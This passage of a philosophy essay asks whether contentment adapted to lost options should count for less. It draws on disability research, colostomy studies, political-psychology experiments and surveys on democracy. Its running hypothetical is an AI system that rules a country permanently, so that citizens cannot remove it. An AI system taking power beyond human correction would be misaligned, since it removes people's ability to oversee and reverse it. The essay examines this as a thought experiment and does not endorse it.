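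But people can have the same kind of reason when they haven't lost any options. A man might make himself like opera because his wife would be happier if he liked it, although he could easily spend his evenings elsewhere. Enoch also thinks that this sort of irrationality doesn't make a preference less autonomous, and that adapting can still be a very good idea. A teenager who lacks the talent to compose may have a much better life if she comes to prefer philosophy even to a great career in music. So this irrationality isn't unique to adaptation, and it isn't by itself a good reason to discount a preference.

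Dorsey therefore seems to be right that adaptation alone does not make a preference defective. Adaptation still weakens Lena's contentment as evidence about the system and as a defence of the decision to remove elections. But these are objections to what others infer from her preference, which may itself have nothing wrong with it. A critic who wants to count it for less has to find another fault, such as a false belief, an injustice or a harm.

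### The tests applied to Marta and Lena

Most of these philosophers ask whether a preference is autonomous, or whether someone should try to change it, rather than how much weight it should get. One assumption behind the table is that a preference counts for less if it fails a test. Another is that Marta and Lena are sincere and know the facts about the hospitals.

| Test | When a preference counts for less | Marta, who chose the system and can help to revoke it | Lena, born under a system that nobody can revoke |
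|---|---|---|---|
| Colburn | It depends on an influence that has to stay hidden | Full weight, unless some other influence is hidden from her, since elections are still an option | Full weight if she keeps her view after learning that the lack of elections may explain it |
| Enoch | Injustice towards her shaped it in the appropriate way | Full weight | Less, if she had a right to a say and its denial shaped her view |
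| Bruckner | She doesn't endorse it on reflection | Full weight if she endorses it | Full weight if she endorses it |
| Frankfurt | She doesn't identify with it wholeheartedly | Full weight if she has no inner conflict | Full weight if she has no inner conflict |
| Friedman | It doesn't reflect what she really cares about | Full weight if it does | Probably full weight if it does, but any coercion makes her reflection less reliable |
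| Westlund | She doesn't hold herself answerable for it | Full weight if she treats challenges as hers to meet | Full weight if she treats challenges as hers to meet |
| Strongly substantive theories | Its content is servile or otherwise unacceptable | Full weight, since she prefers an arrangement that citizens can end | Less, if it is servile to accept permanent rule without a say |
| Oshana | She lacks real power over central parts of her life | Full weight, since she shares the power to end the system | Less, if the system controls enough of her life, however she feels about it |
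| Khader | It conflicts with basic flourishing, she formed it in bad conditions, and she might change it in better ones | Full weight, since she chose in good conditions | Less, if deliberation with her and others shows that she needs a say in order to flourish |

None of the tests discounts Marta's acceptance merely because she is content without elections. She could still fail some of them for personal reasons, such as secretly wishing she cared more about politics or refusing to consider that she might be wrong. But the way her country set up and maintains the arrangement gives no reason to count her view for less.

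The tests give different results for Lena. Bruckner's, Frankfurt's and Westlund's tests would treat her the same as her mother, because Lena may be equally thoughtful, wholehearted and ready to answer critics. This is a weakness if we want to know whether her acceptance justifies the system, since a system nobody can leave may well have produced that acceptance. It is less of a weakness if we want to know whether to respect what Lena says about her own life.

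The tests offered by Enoch, Oshana, Khader and the strongly substantive theorists can distinguish Lena from Marta only if we add a premise about political control: that Lena has a right to a say in public decisions, that these decisions are central enough to her life, that she needs a say to flourish, or that doing without one is servile. Someone who rejects all of these premises can apply the same tests and count Lena's acceptance in full. So none of these tests can show by itself that living without collective control is bad for her.

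Colburn's test doesn't need such a premise. To try it on Lena, we could show her that nearly everyone in countries with regular elections and equally good hospitals wants to keep their vote, and suggest that she would too if she had grown up there. If she loses confidence in her view, that is a reason to suspect a covert influence. If she stays just as confident, she passes, although a thoroughly adapted person might pass too.

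No single test suits every use of Lena's answer. If we are deciding whether her acceptance has the force of consent, Enoch's test is the most relevant, because it depends on whether the people who want to rely on her agreement, or others, produced it by wronging her. If we are deciding whether to let her live as she likes, what she thinks on reflection should matter more than where her preference came from. If we are adding up welfare, Terlazzo's argument and Enoch's comparison with itches are both reasons not to discount her preference merely because of its history.

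The absence of an option isn't enough to discredit a preference under any of the tests. Enoch and Friedman both say that autonomy comes in degrees, but none of the tests includes a discount rate, so a critic who gives Lena's preference half weight has to justify that figure. Even if her preference fails a test, that doesn't give anyone permission to overrule her. Enoch says so directly, and Khader would have outsiders deliberate with her.

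Whichever test we prefer, we would learn more about Lena if her country restored the power to revoke the system. She would gain some of the control that Oshana thinks she lacks, and any injustice in denying her a say would end. She would also have a practical reason to reflect on her view and answer people who disagree with it. If she still preferred the system after several years and a few hard-fought referendums, it would be much harder to argue that her preference should count for less than her mother's.

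## When has discounting people's contentment been a mistake?

Lena could object that most people who doubt her contentment have never lived as she does. Disabled people have long made the same objection. Many say their lives are good, and outsiders often reply that they have merely adapted.

### What disabled people say about their lives

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Among those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3 per cent said they had a good or excellent quality of life, though most outsiders would consider their daily lives undesirable.

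The percentage is a rough guide at best. The interviews were semi-structured (the interviewer had a list of topics but let the conversation develop), and they were meant to explain the paradox rather than measure it. Even if the researchers had chosen all 153 people at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 62 per cent, so we couldn't conclude that most disabled people are content. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that a serious disability always ruins a life, and the interviews supplied dozens if the respondents were right about their own lives.

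Outsiders can expect a disabled person's life to be much worse than the person living it says it is. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, reports that 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency staff expected such a life to be that good. The advocacy group Not Dead Yet compiled these figures to argue against assisted suicide, so it had a reason to pick striking ones, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a 69-point gap.

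Such expectations can lead to deaths. Bioethics Today's *A Disability Perspective on Advance Directives* discusses documents in which people say in advance which treatments they would refuse. A healthy woman might use one to refuse life support if she would be left paralysed, and her doctors might follow it before she had time to find out whether she minded paralysis as much as she expected.

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe several attempts to check whether patients overstate their contentment. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They told half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half that it came from a local university. The two groups reported equal satisfaction on average. In another, dialysis patients and healthy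 people carried handheld computers that beeped at random times for a week and asked about their mood. The patients reported only slightly worse moods than the healthy people.

A sick person might also score a life at 70 that a healthy person would score at 50. To test this, the researchers asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people with neither, to rate 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia. The patients used the scale in the same way as healthy people, but they ranked their own illness as less severe, relative to the other circumstances, than healthy people ranked it. Shifting scales do distort some answers, since older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do. *Misimagining the unimaginable* therefore concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict it. But it would be a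 mistake to dismiss the patients' reports as pretence.

### Assuming what is in dispute

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to the way critics use the idea of adaptation. Suppose a deaf woman says that her life is as good as a hearing person's. A critic replies that deafness is bad for her, so she must have adapted to it and we shouldn't rely on what she says. But they disagree about whether deafness is bad for her, and the critic has dismissed her evidence that it isn't by assuming that it is.

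The same reasoning could dismiss any minority's satisfaction with life. A gay man in a hostile town may have a harder life than his straight brother and still be glad that he is gay. Someone who thinks homosexuality is a misfortune could call his gladness, and that of every other contented gay person, adaptive. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability minority difference* that disabled people are a legitimate minority group too.

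Barnes's main target is Nussbaum. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, explains why Nussbaum's position looks circular. Nussbaum takes people's preferences to lend some support to her list of central capabilities. But she discounts a preference for living without an item on the list if the person has got used to lacking it, while she counts an equally habitual preference for having it. So the list gets its support only from people who already agree with it. Begon adds that Barnes is uncharitable in one respect, since Nussbaum says that disabled people can have all the central capabilities.

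Barnes has a strong case against anyone who assumes that disabled people's contentment must be adaptive because disability is bad. A more careful sceptic could avoid this circular reasoning by arguing that the deaf woman would report contentment whether or not deafness was bad for her. That would make her report weak evidence, but it wouldn't show that her life is bad.

The sceptic also has to explain why disabled people complain about some things and not others. Begon quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that deaf people do not ask to be compensated for being unable to hear, but insist that sign language is as valuable as speech. But few disabled people say that they are happy with exclusion and stigma. If they had come to like whatever they were given, we would expect them to like bad schools and workplaces that exclude them as well. By Elster's reasoning about the devout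 woman who wants other things that the law forbids, their complaints make their contentment with the impairment itself more credible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability* entry regards a different objection as the hardest. Most people think it is good to prevent or correct disabilities and bad to acquire one, which is puzzling if disabilities don't make life worse. Barnes denies that her view would permit anyone to cause a disability or withhold treatment for one, and this seems consistent. A life lived in Portuguese may be as good as one lived in Polish, but someone who replaced a Polish speaker's language with Portuguese overnight would wrong her badly, even if she was content ten years later.

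Barnes still distrusts the contentment of some people, such as kidnap victims and abused wives. She separates intrinsic influences, which are facts about who a person is, from extrinsic ones, such as unjust treatment by others. In her view, we may call a preference adaptive if an extrinsic influence produced it. She counts disability as intrinsic, like sex or sexuality.

### Two things a preference can be wrong about

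Begon doubts that this line is in the right place, because society causes part of what disabled people go through. She wants to keep the concept of an adaptive preference without insulting the people who have one. She distinguishes "well-being adaptive" preferences, which are a poor guide to the person's own interests, from "justice adaptive" preferences, which are a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

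Her example is the Bengal survey in which widows complained of their health far less often than widowers. A widow who gives her food to her children may do so knowingly, because she cares more about them than about herself or expects them to look after her later. Her preference could then be a good guide to her interests, given how few options she has, but it would be no reason to treat the widowers first.

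Begon calls a preference justice adaptive if the person formed it while lacking the central capabilities. She requires people to have had a capability before we rely on their rejection of it, but unlike Nussbaum she doesn't require them to value it. This avoids the circularity, because we can still rely on the judgment of someone who has had a capability and found it worthless. A monk who gave up a comfortable life can testify that comfort is unimportant. A deaf man whom no employer would hire may reasonably stop caring about work, but his indifference doesn't show that deaf people have no claim to jobs.

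Most disabled people's satisfaction passes this test. Begon argues that blindness and deafness do not remove the capability to use one's senses, because that capability does not require all five. She cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote that her world "breathes and throbs with life". Other conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, unavoidably take away a central capability. If people with these conditions said that freedom from pain was unimportant, Begon would still trust them about their own lives, but she would not remove it from the list of central capabilities for everyone else. She thinks hardly any of them would say it was unimportant.

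Begon's separation of interests from entitlements is the most useful part of the reply, because a contented person can be right about her life without that settling what others owe her. But Begon's test still depends on a list of central capabilities, and it has an awkward result for deaf people who want to hear. She says that if society removed every other disadvantage of deafness and a cure became available, they would not be entitled to the cure, because hearing is not a central capability.

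If political control is a central capability, the test would exclude Lena's testimony that people don't need a say, because she has never had one. It is less clear whether it would exclude Marta's, because Begon describes the test in two ways. In one passage, she excludes people who lacked the capability when they formed the preference. That would exclude Marta, who stopped caring about elections only after they had ended. In another, she excludes only people who never experienced the opportunity, which would not exclude Marta, who voted for years. The second version seems fairer to Marta, but it assumes that people who have lived with and without a capability can compare the two accurately, and medical research gives some reason to doubt this.

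### Patients who have lived both ways

In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the end of the bowel through the wall of the abdomen so that waste collects in a bag. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had since had the operation reversed, and recruited 567 members of the public online.

They used a time trade-off, in which a person says how much of her remaining life she would give up to live the rest without the condition. If she would give up 30 months out of 120 to live without a colostomy, she values life with one at 90/120, or 0.75. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation* (Jeong and Cairns, 2016) lists the results, and the last column below shows them converted into months.

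| Group | People | Value of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 95 | 0.84 | about 19 |
| Former patients | 100 | 0.64 | about 43 |
| Members of the public | 567 | 0.63 | about 44 |

The former patients have lived both with and without a colostomy, so a utilitarian who follows Elster might give their view extra weight. If they are right, a colostomy is much worse than current patients think, and current patients have adapted to it.

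The researchers suspect instead that the former patients misremember, and may have applied a theory of what a colostomy must do to a person. This would explain why their answers hardly differ from those of people who have never had one. Large errors of memory do occur in other patients. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* compared the change in older hospital patients' ratings of their health with the change the patients thought had occurred. The two differed by enough to matter clinically for 83 per cent of patients, but for only 8 per cent after adjustment for errors of memory.

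A third possibility is that the former patients remember correctly but had a worse time than people with permanent colostomies. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed 71 patients for up to six months after surgery, 30 with permanent colostomies or similar openings and 41 with reversible ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the reversible group, although the fall was not statistically significant. Symptoms bothered the two groups about equally. The researchers suggest that hope of recovery makes it harder to adapt. If so, people whose colostomies were reversed may never have adapted as well as those who expected to keep theirs. The sample was small, though, and only 33 people gave usable ratings at both the beginning and the end.

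Misremembering is probably a large part of the explanation, because the former patients' average is so close to the public's. But the 2006 survey can't separate the three possibilities, since it questioned each person only once. Researchers would need to question the same patients before and after a reversal. Until then, it would be unsafe to discount current patients' views in favour of those of former patients, who may also have adapted to being well. In *Perceived and Actual Quality of Life With Ulcerative Colitis* (2011), patients who had had their colons removed and patients who had not each favoured the state they were in.

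Current patients' answers also suggest that it is a mistake to treat contentment as proof that people want nothing to change. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, colostomy patients' moods were similar to other people's, yet they would give up a median of 18 months out of 120 to have normal bowels. Many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. After the researchers got healthy people to think about how their feelings about past events had faded, these people expected a better quality of life with a disability, but they would sacrifice just as much to avoid one. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about the range of opportunities open to them, even when a narrow range doesn't make them unhappy.

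The pollster in Marta's country could use the same trade-off and ask how much more rent people would pay to get elections back. If Marta would pay a tenth more, she prefers having elections even if she is perfectly content without them, and a critic of the system can accept both answers without discounting either.

### Losing a vote and losing a limb

Marta could object to having her contentment discounted on some of the same grounds as disabled people. A foreigner who has always voted may imagine her life by focusing on her lack of a vote and forget about her choir, her low rent and her mother's good care. If he then says that she must have adapted because nobody could really be content without a vote, his reasoning is circular in the way Barnes describes.

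But other people took Marta's vote away and could give it back. In Barnes's terms this is an extrinsic influence, so her defence of disabled people's testimony doesn't automatically protect Marta's. It matters whether the handover was unjust, and a critic has to show that it was without assuming that Marta is badly off. Disability also depends partly on other people's decisions, such as building a town hall with steps and no ramp. A wheelchair user may be content with her legs but furious about the steps, and the loss of collective control is more like the steps.

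It also matters who benefits from the contentment. A surgeon gains nothing if his patient becomes content with her colostomy bag, but whoever controls or profits from the AI system gains if citizens stop asking for elections, and so has a motive to encourage acceptance and publicise it. Marta's answer may still be true, but that motive is a reason to check how the pollster got it and who paid him.

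A vote also protects people against future harm. Someone can be content for twenty years without fire insurance, but her contentment is weak evidence about whether she needed it. Marta's good mood reflects how the system has treated her so far, and if the system starts to treat her badly, she will have no way to remove it. Some disabilities also leave people more exposed to future harm, but protection against bad rulers is one of the main purposes of elections.

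Finally, those who impose a political loss can often decide whether it will be permanent. If citizens respond as the patients in *Happily Hopeless* did, a government could make them more satisfied by ruling out any return to elections. Elster's modest conclusion implies that the government could not then cite their satisfaction in its defence. A study of 71 surgical patients can't establish whether voters would respond this way.

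## Do people come to accept losing control?

Psychologists have made two opposite predictions about how people respond to losing a freedom. One is rationalization, in which people see the loss more favourably because they are stuck with it. The other is reactance, in which they value the freedom more because someone threatens it. If a government cancelled elections, rationalization would lead citizens to find reasons for doing without them, while reactance would make them want to vote more than before.

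Experiments support both predictions. In a well-known 1966 study of reactance, people rated a record much more desirable after learning they couldn't choose it as a gift. Before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay, Jimenez and Jost found the opposite tendency (*Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization of the status quo*, 2002). They gave 288 people different impressions of how likely each candidate was to win. People judged an outcome more desirable when it seemed more likely, provided they felt involved in it.

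### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that how people respond to a loss depends on how certain it is. Most rationalization experiments had concerned things that had already happened or definitely would. In reactance experiments, people could usually get around the restriction, for example by buying a record they couldn't have as a gift.

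To test this, they told 76 undergraduates that, according to experts, lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. Some of the other students read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which was likely. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

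Students who thought a law lowering speed limits was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (a standardized coefficient of 0.26, where 0 would mean no difference), while those who thought it was only probable viewed them less favourably (−0.18). Among students who drove often, the coefficients were 0.41 and −0.40, while those who seldom drove showed neither effect. This fits the idea that people rationalize or resist only what affects them. But each group had only about 25 students, and the result for the probable law narrowly missed statistical significance.

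Students in the first experiment who read about a vote may simply have inferred that the law was controversial, and therefore probably a worse idea. The second, larger experiment addressed this objection by having 258 US residents read about either a US or an Indian ban on using a phone while driving. If people were only judging the ban on its merits, its location shouldn't have mattered.

When the ban was certain, people who thought it would apply to Americans cared less about using a phone at the wheel than people who thought it would apply to Indians. When it was only likely, they cared more. Laurin and colleagues report significance tests rather than effect sizes, but their figures imply that the combination of certainty and location explained about 9 per cent of the variation that the other factors didn't explain, a respectable effect for a few sentences of text. A ban with a quite small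 chance of failing provoked about as much reactance as one with a reasonable chance, so even a slim hope may be enough to keep people resisting.

If people respond to losing elections in the same way, contentment would be a misleading guide to which political arrangement is better. In the version of Marta's story where citizens can vote to end the AI system's rule, they have a reason to keep caring about elections, and some may be annoyed for years. In Lena's version, where nobody can end it, they may stop caring. A pollster could then find more contentment in the country whose people had less control.

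But a speed limit is a small loss, and the students gave their opinions minutes after reading about it. Laurin and colleagues suspect that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalize, even if they are certain to take effect. Their example is the US government announcing that it will arrange all marriages from now on. They also think rationalization depends on how permanent a restriction seems, which may differ from how permanent it is.

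### Before and after the change

A loss may seem more certain once it has happened. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies comparing what people thought just before and just after a political change took effect.

The first change was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. Residents surveyed after the ban took effect viewed it more favourably than those surveyed just before. The study was very small, with 29 residents surveyed before and 50 after, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

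For the next study, Laurin asked smokers in Ontario how much of their smoking they did in places where a ban was about to begin, including parks and restaurant patios. When she asked again, the 127 smokers who answered two days before the ban began gave much the same answers as the first time. The 121 who answered two days after it began said they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported. Laurin thinks they adjusted their memories so that the ban would seem like less of a loss. They may also have started smoking less on patios when the ban began, and judged their old habits by their new ones.

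The last study is the best of the three because Laurin preregistered it, publishing her design and analysis plan in advance. She surveyed 621 Americans about Donald Trump in December 2016, shortly before his inauguration in January 2017, and in the three days after it. Their views of him were nearly twice as likely to improve as to worsen. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had wanted another candidate and among people who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

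It's hard to explain this shift by learning. Three days is too short to find out how someone governs, and the shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about him. But it may not all be rationalization. A voter who dislikes a new president may still hope he does well, and rate him slightly higher to express that hope.

Such shifts also vary in size by issue. *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights in the United States rose in the year after the Supreme Court recognized them in *Roe v. Wade*, but attitudes shifted less after the Court legalized same-sex marriage.

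Much larger studies have since found that people react more negatively to policies such as carbon taxes, car bans and vaccination mandates before governments introduce them than afterwards. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) draws on survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 more. The researchers link the change to attention, because during the transition people think more about what they personally will lose than about what society will gain. A driver who minds a car ban less after a year may therefore have started to notice the quieter streets rather than talked herself into liking the ban.

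None of these people had permanently lost their say in government. San Franciscans could elect a council that would bring back the bottles, and Trump's opponents could vote against him four years later. The studies show that people can oppose a change less after it happens than they did before, but not how people respond to losing the power to reverse it.

### Do these findings replicate?

A direct replication of the speed-limit experiment with several hundred drivers would be very useful. In the closest follow-up, *Turning Restriction Into Change* (2019), Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues told 109 students in Salzburg about a plan to make their university greener. Some believed they could choose whether to take part in activities such as collecting rubbish. Others believed they would have to, either permanently or for a six-month trial. If uncertainty provokes reactance, the students who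 expected a trial should have been the most resentful. But neither kind of compulsion raised reactance significantly compared with the voluntary plan.

This failure is weak evidence, because the study was small and collecting rubbish for a university isn't much like giving up a freedom one uses every day. Uhl-Haedicke and colleagues also mention Swiss research that fits the certainty hypothesis. Smoking bans gained acceptance over time in areas with strict rules and were less accepted where the rules were looser. But people in the stricter areas may also have come to enjoy the cleaner air.

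There is more reason to doubt the psychological theory behind rationalization. Many researchers explain rationalization by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Elster also used to explain why the fox stops wanting the grapes. In a common experiment on dissonance, people write an essay in favour of something they oppose, and they are expected to change their minds more if they felt free to refuse. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated such an experiment in many laboratories and did not find the expected effect. Several of the researchers then argued, in *When replication fails* (2024), that one failed experiment doesn't refute the whole theory, since they had tested only one of several methods. That seems right, although the method they tested is one of the main ones.

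A related theory, system justification, holds that people are motivated to see their society's arrangements as legitimate. It has had a similar setback. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists two Japanese experiments from 2026 that failed to find an effect reported in 2005.

These failures make it less certain why people's views improve after a change. They cast less doubt on the improvement itself, which the 2025 research found in tens of thousands of people. The reason still matters, because acceptance is better evidence that a change was good for people if they learned something than if they merely adapted.

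### Years under a regime

A few days after an inauguration may also be too soon to see the kind of adaptation in Marta's story. Surveys of people who have spent decades under different governments are more relevant. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Love for democracy takes time* summarizes a 2015 study by the economists Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln, who used 380,000 individual observations from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013. The longer people had lived in a democracy, the more they supported it. Living in one for about 8.5 more years was associated with the same difference in support as having a secondary rather than only a primary education.

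Fuchs-Schündeln adds that people get used to any political system, so autocracies gain support over time too. If so, twenty years without elections would probably have made people in Marta's country more accepting of not having them, even if the hospitals had not improved.

The two halves of this claim are hard to separate, though. Suppose two women are both 50. One has spent 30 years under democracy and 20 under autocracy, the other the reverse, and the first supports democracy more. Her ten extra years of democracy may have won her over, or the other woman's ten extra years of autocracy may have put her off it. Because the two periods always add up to a person's age, we can't tell which happened from their lengths alone.

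Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, made more progress by also considering how well each regime performed. They used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries between 1981 and 2018. Respondents said, for example, whether it would be good to have the army rule, to have a strong leader who needn't bother with elections, or to have experts make decisions instead of the government.

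The researchers compare people of different ages in the same country. In a country that had elections until a coup in 1965 and again from 1990, a woman of sixty in 2000 would have lived under democracy for about 29 years since she was six, and a woman of forty for only 10. The sixty-year-old might favour democracy simply because she is older, so the researchers check whether the difference in the two women's support for democracy is larger than the usual difference between people of those ages in other countries and at other times.

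Ten more years of democracy raised support for it by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation, which is more than half the difference in support between the United States and Argentina. Almost all of the effect came from democracies that did well on measures such as economic growth, control of corruption, peace and public services. Ten years of an economically successful democracy raised support by between 4 and 8 per cent of a standard deviation, while years of unsuccessful democracy did not raise it significantly.

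Acemoglu and colleagues found little evidence that successful autocracies win people over in the same way. This conflicts with Fuchs-Schündeln's remark, but Acemoglu and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they looked separately at how well autocracies performed. They also found similar effects of democracy among immigrants, who had grown up under one government and answered the survey under another, so it is less likely that something else happening in the respondents' countries explains the results.

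If these findings apply to Marta's country, the AI system's good hospitals would not by themselves make people stop wanting elections. If the elected governments did well, Marta's years of voting should still influence her, because living under a successful democracy affects adults as well as the young. Her daughter Lena has never voted. As people like Lena replace people like Marta, the public could become more accepting of the system without anyone changing her mind, and a newspaper might wrongly report that people had got used to it. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people who once voted accept the system, and 80 per cent of those who never did. When a tenth of adults have never voted, 44 per cent of all adults accept it. When half have never voted, 60 per cent do.

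### Does losing democracy make people want it?

Reactance suggests instead that citizens want democracy more when they start to lose it. Claassen's *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2020, corrected 2023) reached that conclusion. He calls public opinion "thermostatic" because it moves in the opposite direction from what the government supplies, as a thermostat turns the heating up when a room gets colder. In Venezuela, for example, support for democracy rose as Hugo Chávez dismantled democratic institutions.

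Claassen combined many surveys to estimate how strongly each country's public supported democracy in each year. He then fitted a model that, without its other terms, looks like this:

change in support = *a* × (change in democracy) + *b* × (last year's level of democracy)

*a* should be negative if people react against whatever they are given, and *b* should be positive if living in a democracy gradually makes people support it. In the corrected version of his main model, *a* is −0.061 and *b* is 0.007, with both support and democracy measured in standard deviations. So if a country's democracy score fell by one standard deviation in a year, support would rise by about 0.06 standard deviations that year. With corruption added to the model, *b* is almost zero.

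Even if we accept this result, it doesn't fully support Marta's critics. Claassen also separated elections from the parts of democracy that restrain a majority, such as independent courts and individual rights. He detected the thermostatic effect when these restraints changed, but not when electoral democracy did. Marta's country lost both, since no court can overrule the AI system either. On Claassen's figures, we might expect some citizens to react against losing the courts, but we have no reason to expect a reaction against losing elections alone. The model also uses the same number *a* for gains and losses of democracy, so its implications for losses depend partly on countries that were becoming more democratic.

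The correction itself made little difference. Yue Hu, Yuehong Cassandra Tai and Frederick Solt had found two errors in the data, one in the sample size of a Canadian survey and one in how Claassen had counted answers to a question in Asia. Fixing them changed *a* from −0.058 to −0.061, and Claassen concluded that his findings stood.

But *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change* (2024) also raises a more serious objection. Claassen had to sort every answer into support for democracy or lack of it. If a survey asks whether democracy would be very good, fairly good or bad for the country, it isn't obvious where "fairly good" belongs. He also counted people who didn't answer as not supporting democracy, but in an autocracy someone may refuse to answer because she supports democracy and is afraid to say so.

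Hu and colleagues identified four reasonable ways to sort the answers and four to treat the missing ones, and repeated the analysis with all 16 combinations. In 11 of them, an increase in democracy was followed by a significant rise in support within three decades. None of the 16 showed a significant lasting fall. Because they all use the same surveys, the 11 can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence for the older theory that democracy creates its own support. But the results do show that Claassen's conclusion depends on choices that another careful researcher could have made differently.

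The same three researchers describe another problem in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*. Claassen's figure for each country's support is an estimate with a margin of error, but he analysed it as if it were exact, so some of the small changes he tried to explain may have been measurement error. Once Tai and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, the data no longer supported the thermostatic effect or the conclusion of another of his studies, that public support helps democracies survive. Adding more surveys didn't change this.

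The positive results from the 16 combinations probably deserve the same caution, since they come from repeating Claassen's analysis. At present, national surveys don't give us good reason to think that the public will rally to democracy when it declines, and they don't show that the public will get used to the loss.

### Answers given in fear

People may also have lied in any of these surveys. Kuran's account of preference falsification explains how a whole country can appear to accept a government that hardly anyone wants. People decide whether to complain partly based on how many others are complaining, because a lone critic is easier to punish than a crowd.

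Suppose ten people live on Marta's street and all of them privately want elections back. One will say so whatever happens. The others will each speak only after a certain number of neighbours have spoken: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. One speaker isn't enough to prompt anyone else, so a pollster finds that 90 per cent of the street accepts the system. Then one of the two people who needed two others to speak first becomes slightly braver and needs only one. She speaks, which makes two. The other person who needed two then speaks, followed by the one who needed three, and so on until all ten have spoken. Reported acceptance has fallen from 90 per cent to zero, although nobody's private preference has changed.

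Laurin and colleagues, writing during the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, suggest a different explanation of sudden revolts. They propose that citizens rationalize what a regime does as long as it seems permanent, but may start to feel reactance when they learn that people elsewhere have toppled similar regimes. In this account, people really didn't mind at first, whereas in Kuran's they had minded all along. Both accounts predict years of calm followed by a rapid collapse, so we can't tell which is right from a revolution alone. We would need to know what people privately wanted during the calm.

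A list experiment is one way to estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without asking each person directly. A researcher divides respondents at random into two groups and gives one group a list of, say, four harmless statements. She asks how many of them each person agrees with, but not which. The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive statement "I accept living without elections". If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.6, so about 60 per cent of people accept living without elections. The researcher can't tell whether a particular respondent does, unless that person received the longer list and agreed with all five statements or none.

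Frye, Gehlbach, Marquardt and Reuter used this method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017). They showed people lists of politicians and asked how many they supported. They estimated support for Vladimir Putin at around 80 per cent, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly. That gap may exaggerate the effect of fear, because people tend to undercount slightly when a list is longer. The authors concluded that most of Putin's popularity at the time was genuine.

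In China the gap was much wider. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50 and 70 per cent. Fear can therefore account for much of the reported support in one country and very little in another, so its effect has to be measured in each.

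List experiments are also imprecise. If each group has 1,000 people and their counts have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question asked of 1,000 people. Even a perfect list experiment would rule out only untruthful answers, not the other explanations of Marta's acceptance.

Fear may also help explain why researchers disagree about autocracies. If people become more careful about what they say the longer they live under a dictator, his support will seem to grow even if nobody likes him any better. This would look just like the habituation that Fuchs-Schündeln describes.

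### When AI helps to govern

No study has observed people adapting to rule by an AI system, because no population has lived under one. Researchers have instead asked people to imagine governments that use AI for particular tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK experiment that analysed answers from 1,198 people. They read short descriptions either of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions, or of how AI could help with these tasks.

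People trusted the government more when a description mentioned only the benefits of AI than when it described human officials. Average trust rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. Although they liked the results, they also felt a greater loss of control. On another seven-point scale, agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose by 0.36 from an average of 4.14.

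Other descriptions listed the same benefits and added a warning. One warning was that the government might become too dependent on AI and lose the human skills it would need to manage without it. With this warning, the average for loss of control rose to 5.43, and the share of people above the midpoint of the scale rose from 45.4 to 81.6 per cent. Trust fell below its level for human officials. Warnings that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or to understand how it made them, had similar effects. Depending on which of the three warnings they read, 65.6 to 70.5 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

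The warning about dependence described something hard to reverse, so the speed-limit experiment might lead us to expect people to rationalize it, but they did the opposite. This doesn't clearly contradict the experiment, because the descriptions were hypothetical. Nobody had told people that the dependence was certain, so they could still hope the government would decide against using AI in this way.

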